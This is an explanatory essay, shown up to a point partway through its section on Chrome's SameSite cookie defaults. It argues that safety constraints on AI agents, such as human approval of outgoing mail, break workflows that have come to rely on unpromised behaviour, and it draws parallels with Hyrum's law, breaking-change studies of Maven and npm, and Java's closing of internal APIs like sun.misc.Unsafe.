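# Why safety constraints are hard to add once people depend on AI agents

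## How people come to depend on behaviour that nobody promised

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to do things like run code, read mail or change files, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. People and programs come to rely on agent behaviour that the maker never promised, and restricting the agent later for safety breaks some of what depends on that behaviour. In a hypothetical case, a wholesale company's mail assistant has always been able to send messages without asking. After a confidential price list goes to the wrong customer, the company changes a setting so that a person must approve every message before it is sent.

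On the first morning, the assistant has no fault that anyone could report, but the order confirmations it wrote overnight are still in a queue, and one supplier stopped taking orders at six. A script in the accounts department marks an invoice as issued when a copy of the outgoing email reaches a certain folder. No copies have arrived, so forty invoices count as unissued. The clerk who used to answer the shared inbox moved to another department last spring, and nobody is now assigned to read drafts.

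The approval step is a constraint, meaning a limit on what an agent may do or access, set to prevent harm. Refusals and narrower permissions are constraints too. Sending unattended was an unspecified behaviour, something the assistant did in practice although no manual or contract promised it. The script, the supplier and the accounts department are dependents, meaning people, programs or organisations that rely on a given behaviour. A breaking change is one that makes something built on a system fail. Adding the approval step is a behavioural break, because the send command still accepts the same request but what happens next is different. Engineers call the old behaviour load-bearing because other work fails when somebody removes it.

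### Hyrum's law

Software engineers had this problem long before there were AI agents. Hyrum Wright worked at Google on its core C++ libraries and then on large migrations. Both jobs involved changing shared code and dealing with everything across the company that used it. Wright kept finding that trivial changes to a library broke some distant system. Titus Winters named this observation Hyrum's law. It concerns APIs, the sets of commands through which one program uses another. According to the law, once an API has enough users, the promises in its contract stop mattering and "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody."

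Much of the reason is arithmetic. Let p be the chance that any one user relies on some odd behaviour, and n the number of users. If users act independently, the chance that none of them relies on it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 10,000:

| Users | Chance that at least one relies on the behaviour | Expected number who do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
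| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

The chance of affecting at least one user passes 50% at about 6,900 users. Few changes affect only one odd behaviour. If a release alters five, each with the same p, the chance of affecting at least one of 10,000 users rises to 99.3%.

The formula is cruder than it looks, because users copy from the same tutorials and templates and so tend to rely on the same behaviour. A change may affect nobody or several hundred people at once. The formula also doesn't measure how much those people lose. One failed test among 100,000 users doesn't justify keeping a behaviour. How often changes do real damage has to be measured, as researchers have done for software libraries.

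The longer a behaviour goes unchanged, the higher p rises. Programmers learned this from hash tables, a common way of storing items in memory. Java's documentation warns that a hash table may return its items in any order and that the order may change, but in practice it stayed the same for years at a time. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, a Google engineer's account from 2021, estimates that a large company may have thousands of places in its code that depend on the order, mostly by accident. Typically, a programmer writes a test, sees it pass and moves on, without noticing that it passes only because another test happens to run first.

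People can also come to depend on such behaviour indirectly, without knowing where it comes from. *Software Engineering at Google* describes a library that copies values out of a hash table into a reply to another program. The second program's developer may come to depend on the order of those values without knowing that a hash table is involved. Some programming languages now scramble the order on purpose to prevent this, but some code uses the scrambled order as a source of random numbers and would break if the scrambling were removed. The problem persists in LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) calls dependence on unspecified behaviour the law's most common form in a compiler, and lists hash order first.

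### What is different about an agent

Most of what matters about an agent is missing from any manual, whereas a well-kept software library has a manual that covers most of what its users need. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) reviewed the terms and documentation of five model providers and one hosting platform and found no contract that guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes. Four of the providers offer fixed version names. Only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind such a name will stay the same, but its promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, default settings or safety filters. A provider can therefore add a constraint without changing the name, as Anthropic did in July 2026 when it redeployed its model Fable 5 with the same weights (the numbers that training produces) and a new safety filter.

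Customers cannot easily solve this problem by writing every requirement into the prompt, the written instructions a model works from. When Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) added more and more requirements to the prompt in *What Prompts Don't Say*, the model's performance fell by as much as 19%.

An agent also varies from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Their consistency score for a task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Scores were low for every model. The agents chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) found that between 18% and 46% of tasks,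 depending on the agent, did not get the same result (pass, partial or fail) in all five identical runs.

Variation protects against Hyrum's law only when the whole behaviour varies. Google's Java team fixed its hash-order problem by changing the order with every run, so that nobody could depend on it. The mail assistant's wording and the order of its steps change from day to day, but it always sends without asking, and the company has come to depend on that. Variation also makes smaller breaks hard to see. A user whose agent used to finish nine jobs in ten, and now finishes eight, can put it down to bad luck for weeks.

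People also come to depend on an agent's permissions. A library usually has only the access of the program that calls it, but an agent often has its own, and people plan around it. If the mail assistant can open the finance folder, the sales staff will start asking it for customers' credit limits, whether or not anyone meant them to have those. Users also widen the permissions themselves. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, wrote that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and that people grant it more freedom as they gain experience.

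Finally, much of what an agent produces goes to other software first. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a catalogue of failures between people and agents, describes agents that retrieve, transform and pass along information before it reaches anyone, which makes its origin hard to trace. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a similar point about chains in which one model plans, another executes and a third evaluates. Someone who depends on an agent may be two or three steps away from it and not know that it exists, and nobody can send them a warning.

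### Three ways reliance forms

The most familiar form of dependence is code that somebody writes to rely on the behaviour, like the accounts script. With language models, developers can easily do this without noticing. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers, describing products) and left some of them out of the prompts. In 41.1% of cases the models met the unwritten requirement more than 98% of the time anyway. A developer who sees that has no reason to write the requirement down. But when the model behind the prompt changed, compliance with 5.9% of the unwritten requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly twice the rate for written ones. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures have probably changed, though not necessarily for the better. The stronger models met more of the unwritten requirements,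 which gives developers more unpromised behaviour to depend on without noticing.

Reliance also becomes part of working routines and staffing. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, found this while trying to measure something else. It was paying 57 experienced open-source developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and it randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks part of the reluctance came from cutting the pay, which had been $150 an hour in its earlier study. Still, these developers had a median of ten years' experience, and all of them had worked without such tools until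 recently. Anthropic now puts the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, which is half of a full-time job.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, went four working days without language models. The participants postponed some tasks, dropped others, and misjudged how long the rest would take. Asking another person for help felt like an imposition. Some realised only then that they had been handing over the core of their profession. The researchers chose these ten people for their dependence, so they don't represent the average office, and both studies removed AI entirely, whereas a constraint usually removes one ability. But staffing changes are harder to reverse than any effect a four-day experiment can detect. The wholesaler gave its clerk's hours to another department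 and would need a budget to get them back.

Third, people stop practising a skill or making a check. Mitchell and colleagues trace this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less practised its operator is when it fails. The evidence for a loss of skill is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known finding, by Budzyń and colleagues. They followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that points out growths during colonoscopy. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the objections that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors'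 performance did not fall significantly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) describe a planned trial in Norway from 2021 to 2025, with 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations, which found no significant loss once the AI was gone. Among the experienced doctors, the detection rate, on a slightly different measure, was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after.

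Learners may be more vulnerable than experts to losing AI help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants who had asked for AI help did worse after the experimenters removed it. Their performance depended more on how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

A check can lapse even when the person who did it still has the skill. The wholesaler's clerk can still read a draft well, but she no longer knows which customers have special terms and has no time set aside to find out. This matters for safety because many constraints return decisions to a person, and they work only if that person still has the time and knowledge to make those decisions.

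### Why a safety constraint differs from other breaking changes

Most breaking changes are side effects of other changes, and maintainers can often deal with them reasonably well by restoring the old behaviour. For example, Java 7 changed the hash order, which caused problems for JUnit, a widely used tool for testing Java programs, because it also changed the order in which tests ran. According to *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, JUnit's maintainers specified an order that matched the old one instead of asking users to repair their tests, so they now guaranteed an order that had previously been accidental.

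Whoever adds a safety constraint cannot restore the old behaviour, because that behaviour was the danger. If the wholesaler allowed unattended sending again, the overnight confirmations and the accounts script would work again, but another price list could go astray.

Security fixes in ordinary software are a close parallel. Developers scrambled hash order partly to defend against hash flooding, an attack in which someone feeds a program items chosen to make its hash table very slow. Programs that had relied on the order broke, but hardly any needed that particular order, so programmers could fix them by sorting the items. The overnight confirmations, however, needed exactly what the constraint removes, and rewriting code can't fix that because there is nobody to ask at three in the morning.

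A constraint also affects harmless actions, because the agent sends harmful and useful messages with the same command. The approval step delays thousands of harmless confirmations to catch one misdirected price list. A stricter rule that banned certain messages would produce false blocks, legitimate actions that a constraint stops by mistake. Dependents notice the delays and false blocks the same morning and can measure them, while a prevented leak leaves no trace, so complaints against a constraint tend to be better supported than the case for it. Every month of delay adds dependents, but a company that acts in the first month has to guess which abilities will turn out to be dangerous.

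## Software libraries: how often changes break the programs that use them

Programmers share code through public archives that keep old versions, so researchers can test years later what a change broke. The archives hold packages, which are bundles of code that other programs can download and use. Each package has a name and a version number. A library is a package that others build on. Most of the measurements come from two archives, Maven Central for the language Java and npm for JavaScript.

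A program's direct dependencies are the packages its author chose and listed. Those packages need other packages, which have dependencies of their own, and everything below the first level is an indirect (or transitive) dependency. The program's author seldom picked these and may never have heard of them. *I depended on you and you broke me* (Venturini, Cogo and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 count in which half of the npm packages that used others had at least 22 indirect dependencies, and a quarter had at least 95.

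Semantic versioning is the usual convention for warning users that a change may break something. A version number has three parts, as in 4.10.6. The maintainer raises the last part (the patch number) for a bug fix and the middle part (the minor number) for a new feature, and neither should break anything that worked before. A rise in the first part (the major number) means that users may have to change their own code. For versions that start with zero, there is no guarantee of compatibility. Unless a program's author specifies otherwise, npm automatically accepts later minor and patch releases of the libraries it uses, so the program can start running on different code without the author choosing to update it.

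The convention is voluntary, and maintainers have to judge whether a change will break someone's program before anyone has tried it. If Hyrum's law holds, they will often get this wrong.

### Kinds of break, and why maintainers cause them

Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, reviewed 97 studies of the problem. They searched three academic databases in April 2026, found 2,750 different papers, and sorted them by title and abstract with the help of a language model. They read 55 in full and kept 50, then found 47 more by following citations in both directions. They classify a breaking change by four properties:

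- Its nature. A syntactic change alters the interface, for instance by deleting or renaming a command, and a behavioural change does not.
- When the failure appears: when somebody compiles the program (translates it into a form the machine can run), when the machine joins the program to the library, or only when the program runs.
- Its scope, meaning whether it arrives through a direct or an indirect dependency, and whether it affects many users or few.
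- The status of the part that changed, which the maintainer may have declared public, internal, experimental or due for removal.

Some programmers use parts of libraries that the maintainers have marked as internal. In one of the reviewed studies, about 4.8% of the Maven programs did this, and 20.6% of their updates failed, compared with 11.6% of updates overall.

Most breaking changes with recorded reasons came from deliberate work on the code. For *Why and How Java Developers Break APIs* (2018), researchers monitored 400 Java libraries for four months and emailed developers about changes that looked breaking. By the review's count, 32% of the study's 59 breaking changes were made to support a new feature, 29% to simplify the interface and 24% to make the code easier to maintain. In a larger npm study of 1,519 breaking changes, 62% improved the design of an interface, 31% removed redundant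 code and the rest improved names. Bug fixes were the smallest group the review could identify. Maintainers who change code deliberately may still not foresee whose programs will break.

This list has no separate category for safety. The closest is what Chen and colleagues call defensive design, which includes checking inputs more strictly and narrowing access to parts of the code. Some of those changes must closely resemble safety constraints, but the studies don't count them separately.

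Behavioural breaks are harder to detect than deleted commands, which cause a compiler error at the line that used them. If a command still exists but returns something different, the program compiles and runs, and only a test that checks the result will reveal the problem. Most projects don't have enough such tests. In one Java study that the review covers, projects' tests exercised 58% of calls to direct dependencies and 21% of calls to indirect ones. When researchers planted faults in the dependencies, the tests caught 47% of those in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones.

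*Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on using AI agents to repair such breaks, describes a chat plugin that ran polls about where to get coffee. The plugin used a JavaScript library, lodash, to pick three cafés at random. In a later version of lodash, the same command ignored the number three and returned one item. The plugin still ran, but it stored an empty list of cafés. Six tests failed, and the error messages named only the test file, not lodash.

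Scikit-Learn, a Python library for machine learning, once changed the default value of a setting. In an example from the review, this raised a model's accuracy from 5% to 82% without producing an error. A user would have had just as little warning if accuracy had fallen.

Research has concentrated on syntactic breaks, which are easier to count than behavioural ones. Of the 21 papers in the review that deal with the nature of breaks, 18 examined syntactic breaks and 9 examined behavioural ones. In the npm study, however, 68% of the breaking changes were behavioural.

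### Broken releases and broken programs

Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017) made the first large measurement in *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository*. They used a July 2011 copy of Maven Central, with 22,205 libraries, and compared each release with the one before it. They counted a change as breaking if a program built against the old version could fail to link with the new one, whether or not any such program existed. By that measure, 30% of releases contained a breaking change. Version numbers were little help to users, since breaking changes appeared in 35.8% of major releases, 35.7% of minor releases and 23.8% of patch releases.

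To measure the damage, they also put breaking changes into a library's code one at a time, recompiled the programs that used the library, and counted the new errors. Processing the archive took 100 computers about 20 days. They concluded that the impact on users was significant.

Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Bad?*, repeated the work and disagreed. They pointed out that nobody had developed the older study's detection tool since 2005, and that inserting a single change into a library can break other parts of it and cause errors that no real release would. They wrote a better detector and extended the data to 2018. They also dropped every release that no outside program used. Only 12% of the items in the archive had an outside user, so this removed most of the archive and left 119,879 upgrades.

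They also checked whether each program in a random sample would break if it moved to the next release of a library it used. They found that 7.9% would.

| Type of release | Releases with a breaking change | Programs that would break |
|---|---|---|
| Early development (version 0) | 26.7% | 16.8% |
| Major | 61.8% | 11.7% |
| Minor | 37.9% | 7.8% |
| Patch | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| All | 22.0% | 7.9% |

The two columns explain most of the apparent conflict between the studies. A maintainer can break an interface without affecting anyone who uses it. When Ochoa and colleagues ran their method on the 2011 data, 32.2% of releases contained a breaking change, much as before, but only 9.5% of programs would have failed. Maintainers also became more careful over time, with the share of minor and patch releases containing a breaking change falling from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. The paper's headline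 figure, that 83.4% of upgrades respect semantic versioning, slightly overstates compliance because major and early-development releases count as compliant whatever they contain.

Researchers disagree about why so few programs break. Ochoa and colleagues think that maintainers probably make their breaking changes in parts that few people use. The 2026 review cites a study that suggests it is luck instead. On average, other libraries never use 87% of a Maven library's public commands, and popular commands break about as often as unpopular ones, probably because maintainers can't tell which are popular. I find the second explanation more convincing because it doesn't require maintainers to know something they can't easily find out.

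The 7.9% also describes updating one library by one release, and real updates are usually bigger. *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (2023) examined 142,355 direct dependencies of Maven programs and found that 71.6% were out of date. Of the updates to these, 11.6% broke the program. The review gives 4.35% for updates to the next version only, so postponing updates makes each one riskier. The risk also grows with the number of libraries. If a program uses nine libraries and each upgrade has an independent 7.9% chance of breaking it, the chance that upgrading all nine breaks something is 1 − 0.921⁹, or about 52%.

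Venturini and colleagues studied npm by running programs instead of comparing interfaces, so they could catch behavioural breaks too. They drew 384 packages at random, rebuilt each release with the dependencies it would have had at the time, and ran its tests. Of 3,230 releases, 1,276 failed, and the researchers examined every failure by hand to find the cause. A change in a dependency had broken 13.9% of the releases, and 45 of the 384 packages (11.7%) had broken this way at least once. Nearly nine in ten of these breaks came from minor or patch releases, which npm installs automatically.

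Indirect dependencies caused 57.8% of the breaks on npm but only about a fifth on Maven, so the review's statement that most breaks arrive indirectly holds for npm but not for Java. Such breaks can take years to appear. In November 2015 the maintainers of one npm package changed the type of object that a function returned. Nothing failed until August 2018, when another package began checking objects more strictly and a third package that relied on both could no longer be installed.

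### Behavioural breaks in Java libraries

The Maven studies compared interfaces and so missed changes in behaviour. Mostafa and colleagues measured these changes in 2017 across 68 pairs of successive versions of 15 Java libraries. *Taming Behavioral Backward Incompatibilities via Cross-Project Testing and Analysis*, by Chen, Hassan and colleagues, outlines the study's design. Ochoa and colleagues report that 76.5% of the releases changed behaviour incompatibly. That figure doesn't show how many users were affected, and most of the changes may have hurt nobody. Still, it is more than twice the share that Raemaekers and colleagues found by looking at interfaces alone.

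*Who Broke Me?* found that maintainers had documented only 27.7% of these incompatibilities. Of the bugs that such changes caused in other people's programs, 18% remained unfixed, although most developers had tried. A related poster based on 126 bug reports, *A study on behavioral backward incompatibility bugs in Java software libraries* (2017), found that the developers of the affected programs, not the library's maintainers, made 67% of the fixes.

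About 36% of the 296 incompatibilities needed more than a simple check to detect, but these caused 54% of the real bugs. This is presumably because developers catch many of the easier ones before anyone files a report.

### Who pays for a change

Communities of programmers differ in who does the work when a library changes. Bogart, Kästner and colleagues compared three of these communities in *How to Break an API* (2016). In Eclipse, a programming environment that people extend with plug-ins, maintainers do most of this work. They keep old interfaces working for years, even when this leaves them with awkward code they would like to clean up.

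CRAN, the archive for the statistical language R, is centrally controlled by volunteers who expect all packages to work together in their current versions. A maintainer whose update would break other packages has to warn their authors, who must then repair the packages or risk having them removed from the archive. This gives R users packages that mostly work together, but everyone who writes packages has to meet deadlines.

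In npm, maintainers may make breaking changes as long as they raise the major version number, and users adapt their code when they decide to upgrade. Venturini and colleagues measured how long recovery took when a breaking change was unannounced. The maintainer who caused the break fixed it in half of the cases, in a median of seven days. When the affected package had to recover by itself, the median was 134 days.

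### What carries over to agents

Behavioural breaks are almost as hard to detect with AI agents as with software libraries. No compiler will flag the wholesaler's accounts script when an approval step stops it working. The wholesaler's supplier also depends on the agent indirectly, as a programmer depends on a package four levels down.

The low share of broken programs, 7.9%, probably doesn't apply to safety constraints on AI agents. It is low because most of a library goes unused, whereas people add a safety constraint to an ability that somebody is using, often heavily. But a narrow constraint, such as a ban on sending one confidential file, might affect almost nobody, so we can't use the figure to predict whether a constraint would disrupt a larger or smaller share of users.

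The largest difference is that a library's user can keep the old version. An npm user can name one exact version, or keep a file that records the version of every direct and indirect dependency from the last time everything worked. Many people don't upgrade. *Who Broke Me?* cites a study in which 81.5% of systems had outdated dependencies, and users often ignore maintainers' warnings that a feature will be removed. The old version lacks later security fixes, but the user decides when to upgrade. As a result, the people who most object to a new restriction in a library get it last or never.

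A hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, gives users much less choice, as Anthropic's new filter on Fable 5 showed. Ordinary web services are a closer comparison than libraries, and the 2026 review covers some of them. In one study, 1,211 of 3,075 web services had removed an address that programs could call and had not first marked it for removal. DHIS2, a health-information system, made a change much like narrowing what an agent may do. A new version required a different permission for one kind of calculation, so a program with only the old permission would lose access even though its request had not changed.

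A company that runs an agent on its own computers with downloaded model weights can still refuse an update that adds a constraint and keep using its current version, as a user of a software library can.

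## Java: closing internal interfaces that programs had come to use

Users of the Java programming language can also stay on an old version, which gave them some power when its maintainers decided to close off internal parts of the platform. The maintainers, led by Oracle, publish each large change as a numbered Java Enhancement Proposal (JEP). They set out the plan in 2015 and had closed most of the internal parts by 2021. The best-known internal part is sun.misc.Unsafe, a class (a bundle of related commands, called methods). It still works in late 2026, but programs that use it now trigger a warning.

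### How outside programs came to use Unsafe

The Java virtual machine, which runs Java programs, manages their memory and checks each access to it, so a mistake usually causes an error message rather than corrupted data. Java's own code sometimes needs to skip those checks, so in 2002 the maintainers added a set of commands called Unsafe. They assumed that only Java's own code would use it, with careful checks beforehand, and that safe public commands would eventually replace it (Pressler and Buckley, 2024, *JEP 471*). But at the time they had no way to stop other programs from using it.

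Outside programmers often had good reasons to use Unsafe. It was faster than the official tools for some operations, and it could handle blocks of memory larger than the official limit of 2 GB. Other programmers copied code from online forums. Use of Unsafe spread even though, from 2006, the Java compiler printed a warning that it "may be removed in a future release," which programmers could not switch off.

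For *Use at Your Own Risk* (2015), Mastrangelo, Ponzanelli and colleagues searched the compiled code of the latest versions of 86,479 Maven Central packages for calls to Unsafe. Only 817 packages, about 1%, called it directly, but 21,297 (25%) depended on it directly or through other packages. The true share could be higher, because the search missed code that looked up Unsafe by name while running, and almost half of the packages did not list their dependencies. It could also be lower, because a package may list a dependency it never uses.

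The researchers identified 14 purposes for which programmers used Unsafe. The purpose with the most dependent packages was creating an object without running its constructor, the code that normally sets it up. Testing tools do this to make stand-in objects, and other libraries do it when reloading saved data. Only 88 packages used this technique, but 14,794 depended on them. At the low end, 21 packages used Unsafe to load code without security checks, and 294 depended on those.

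Java already had supported alternatives for five of the 14 purposes, though they were often slower. Unsafe was also dangerous, because a single line of code that uses it to free a protected area of memory crashes the whole virtual machine.

### Resistance before Java 9

Java 9 was going to divide the platform into modules, units that expose only chosen parts to outside code. In mid-2015 the plan was to block access to Unsafe as well.

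Luck, Engelbert and colleagues (2015), Java specialists from several companies and the London Java user group, objected in the draft *What to do about sun.misc.Unsafe*. They agreed that removing Unsafe was a good idea in general, but many organisations had told them they could not move to Java 9 without replacements for Unsafe's safer functions. The draft listed more than 30 affected products, including the widely used Spring, Hadoop and Cassandra. Two of the contributors worked for Hazelcast, whose data-storage product was on the list.

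The group argued that removing Unsafe could make programs less safe, because projects could write the same functions in the language C, and these separately maintained versions would be less safe than one shared class. It asked Oracle to deprecate Unsafe, meaning to announce its future withdrawal, or to keep it available behind a setting until replacements were ready.

Oracle gave way in August 2015. *JEP 260* (Reinhold, 2015) divided the internal interfaces into critical ones, whose functions outsiders could hardly build themselves, and non-critical ones. Java 9 would close the non-critical interfaces, along with any critical ones that already had a supported replacement in Java 8. Much of what Unsafe did had no such replacement, so it stayed open. Computerworld quoted Hazelcast's Christoph Engelbert: "Fortunately, Oracle seems to listen to the people."

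The maintainers had some evidence about which parts mattered. An Oracle engineer had run a survey, InfoQ's *Unsafe Survey* (2014), that asked developers which of Unsafe's methods they used and why. The maintainers also analysed large collections of code, including Maven Central.

They later made a second concession. In March 2016 Reinhold's draft still described most internal parts as "inaccessible by default", but under the final text Java 9 blocked access only at compile time. Programs that were already compiled could keep using the old internal parts, and the proposal left blocking that access to a later release.

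### Closing the internal parts in stages

The table lists each step in the closure, including the later steps for Unsafe.

| Release | What changed | What could fail | Remaining way round | Supported replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java 9, September 2017 | Compiler blocked most internal parts | Building code that named them | Options that open named parts; compiled programs kept access | Required for critical parts only |
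| Java 16, March 2021 | Running programs lost access by default | Programs and libraries that used internal parts | One setting restored access | Existed for most commonly used parts |
| Java 17, September 2021 | That setting stopped working | Programs that relied on the setting | Options that open named parts | As for Java 16 |
| Java 23, September 2024 | Maintainers deprecated Unsafe's memory methods | Nothing, but the compiler warned | Programmers could silence the warning | One from 2017, one from 2024 |
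| Java 24, March 2025 | Running programs triggered a warning | Nothing, apart from the added warning | A setting silenced the warning | As for Java 23 |

From Java 9 to Java 15, the "illegal-access" setting let programs use the old internal parts at run time. By default, Java printed a warning only the first time a program did so. *JEP 396* (Buckley and Reinhold, 2020) says that the maintainers gave the setting a provocative name to discourage its use. The warnings had limited effect because some library maintainers told application developers that they could safely ignore them.

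JEP 396 made Java 16 deny access to internal interfaces by default. This could break frameworks that used a protected method to load new classes, although a public replacement had existed since Java 9. It could also break code that used an internal time-zone class, for which an alternative had existed since Java 8. But programs that used an internal class to create self-signed security certificates had no standard replacement, and the maintainers referred them to outside libraries. Anyone who wasn't ready could switch the old access back on.

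*JEP 403* (Buckley and Reinhold, 2021) removed that choice in Java 17. Users could still open individual internal parts, but only by naming each one. The remaining dependence became easier to find because every exception now appeared in a program's launch options or in its own files.

The maintainers gave two main reasons for the closure. First, some of the internal parts performed privileged operations or exposed sensitive data such as cryptographic keys, so outside access to them put the platform's security at risk. Second, preserving parts they had never promised to keep took time away from improving Java. The closure later became part of a wider programme to restrict features that can undermine the protection of a program's code and data. *JEP draft: Integrity by Default* (Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold, 2023) describes this programme. When a developer complained about it on a mailing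 list, Reinhold replied in *New candidate JEP* (2024) that he knew of "no serious steward of the Java Platform" who did not support the effort.

### Withdrawing Unsafe's memory methods

Of Unsafe's 87 methods, 79 read or change memory. The maintainers needed two replacements before they could withdraw those 79 methods. The first, for memory that Java manages, arrived with Java 9 in 2017. The second, for memory outside Java's control, became permanent in Java 22 in March 2024. Two months earlier, in January, Pressler (2024) wrote in *Draft JEP* that the withdrawal could begin.

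JEP 471 divides the withdrawal into five phases: compiler warnings, run-time warnings, errors by default, and then removal in two parts. The maintainers had already removed several less popular methods more simply. In Java 11, for example, they removed Unsafe's method for loading code, after introducing a replacement in Java 9. Pressler and Buckley report that these removals had very little impact, but they expected the memory methods to be harder to remove because far more people knew about them. The small impact fits the low number of dependents that Mastrangelo and colleagues had counted for the code-loading method.

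The one method that will stay, which creates objects without calling a constructor, had the most dependents in 2015. The maintainers have no replacement for it yet and describe providing one as a long-term project.

The replacements deliberately leave out some of what Unsafe could do. Unsafe lets a program read an item from an array (a numbered list in memory) without checking that the item exists, but the new commands make that check. Pressler and Buckley accept that this makes some programs slightly slower, in return for a large gain in safety. Part of Unsafe's speed came from skipping the checks, so a replacement for a dangerous ability can't always preserve everything its users valued.

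*JEP 498* (Pressler and Buckley, 2024) then turned on the second phase, the warnings for running programs, in Java 24. One library author complained in the bug tracker of OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, that the warnings had come too soon. Most libraries still had to support Java 21, which lacked the second replacement, so their authors would have to write and maintain two versions of their code. The library author predicted that most applications would silence the warnings instead.

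JavaFX, a toolkit for graphical programs that is also developed within OpenJDK, had the same difficulty. OpenJDK's engineers judged the new commands the best long-term solution, but adopting them meant requiring at least Java 22. According to OpenJDK's *Release Note*, users had to add the silencing option to avoid the warning until JavaFX 25. The complaint therefore had some merit. The maintainers had waited more than three years after Java 9 before denying access to other internal parts, but they began warning about the methods covered by the second replacement only a year after that replacement became permanent.

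The third phase is running later than some expected. Inside Java (2025), a site run by Oracle's Java team, forecast that using Unsafe's memory methods would cause an error by default in Java 26, although JEP 498 had allowed for a later release. Java 27 came out in September 2026, and none of the four finished features listed in *Java 27 features* (Aboullaite, 2026) concerns Unsafe. Programs can apparently still use the memory methods with only a warning, nine years after the first replacement appeared.

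### How quickly users moved

Neither JEP 396 nor JEP 403 gives a count of users who had moved to newer versions. Both justify going ahead on the grounds that developers had had more than three years to adapt and many library maintainers had finished doing so. The library author's complaint suggests that plenty of users were still on Java 21 after newer versions had appeared. Foojay's guide *Upgrading from Java 21 to 25* came out in October 2026, about a year after Java 25.

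Many organisations use only Java's long-term support releases, such as Java 21 and Java 25, which receive fixes for years. They can therefore miss a whole stage of a gradual change. A company that went directly from Java 11 to Java 17 never ran Java 16, the only release that denied access by default but let users restore it with one setting. A company going from Java 21 to Java 25 sees both sets of warnings about Unsafe at once. Gradual enforcement gives people time to adapt only if they use the intermediate versions or read the announcements.

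Java's maintainers did close most of the internal parts. This took six years from the first proposal to the release that removed the general exemption. It depended on replacements, so the maintainers left open any widely used function that had no replacement. The provider of a hosted AI model doesn't have to persuade anyone to upgrade, so it can impose a constraint much faster, even before a replacement exists.

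During the years Java's maintainers spent building replacements for Unsafe, careless use of it could still crash a program or corrupt its data. The maintainers judged that risk tolerable. A company whose agent has just sent out a confidential price list may not be able to wait years to restrict it.

### The Security Manager: an early constraint that was optional

Java had included another constraint, the Security Manager, since its early days. It could stop a program from reading files or opening network connections, for example, but ordinary programs ran without it unless somebody switched it on. Few did, and the maintainers eventually decided that its protection no longer justified the work of maintaining it. They deprecated it in Java 17 (JEP 411) and permanently disabled it in Java 24 (JEP 486). According to Foojay, the old commands still exist for the few programs that use the Security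 Manager, but Java can no longer turn it on.

Java had the Security Manager long before Java 9 introduced module boundaries, but most programmers never had to work within its limits. Switching it on for everyone later would have broken programs much as a new constraint would. The wholesaler would have had the same trouble if its mail assistant had come with an approval step that was switched off. The module boundaries, by contrast, apply to everyone by default, and users must ask for exceptions.

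## Web browsers: one cookie restriction that succeeded and one that was abandoned

Java's Security Manager protected few programs because somebody had to switch it on. Browsers had a similar optional protection for cookies, and in 2020 Google made it the default in Chrome, the most widely used browser. That year Google also promised a much larger restriction on cookies, which it later abandoned.

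A cookie is a small piece of text that a website gives to a visitor's browser. The browser stores it and sends it back on later visits, which lets a shop keep track of what is in a basket and a bank keep a customer logged in. Many pages also load adverts, videos or login boxes from other sites. When a page makes the browser contact another site, this is called a cross-site request, and browsers traditionally attached the other site's cookies to it. A third-party cookie belongs to a site other than the one the person is visiting.

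Criminals can exploit this through cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes the browser send a command to another site where the visitor has logged in. Duo's *Google rolls out SameSite cookie changes to Chrome* gives the example of transferring funds. Because the browser attaches the login cookie, a bank may carry out a payment that its customer never requested. Advertisers use the same mechanism for tracking. A company with adverts on thousands of sites gets its own cookie back from all of them, so it can work out which pages a person has read.

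### SameSite: a new default with an opt-out

Since 2016, developers have been able to label a cookie with one of three SameSite settings, according to The Register's *Google warns devs as it tightens Chrome cookie security* (2019). "Strict" keeps the cookie out of all cross-site requests, "lax" makes an exception when the person follows a link to the cookie's own site, and "none" allows the cookie in all requests. Chrome had treated unlabeled cookies as "none".

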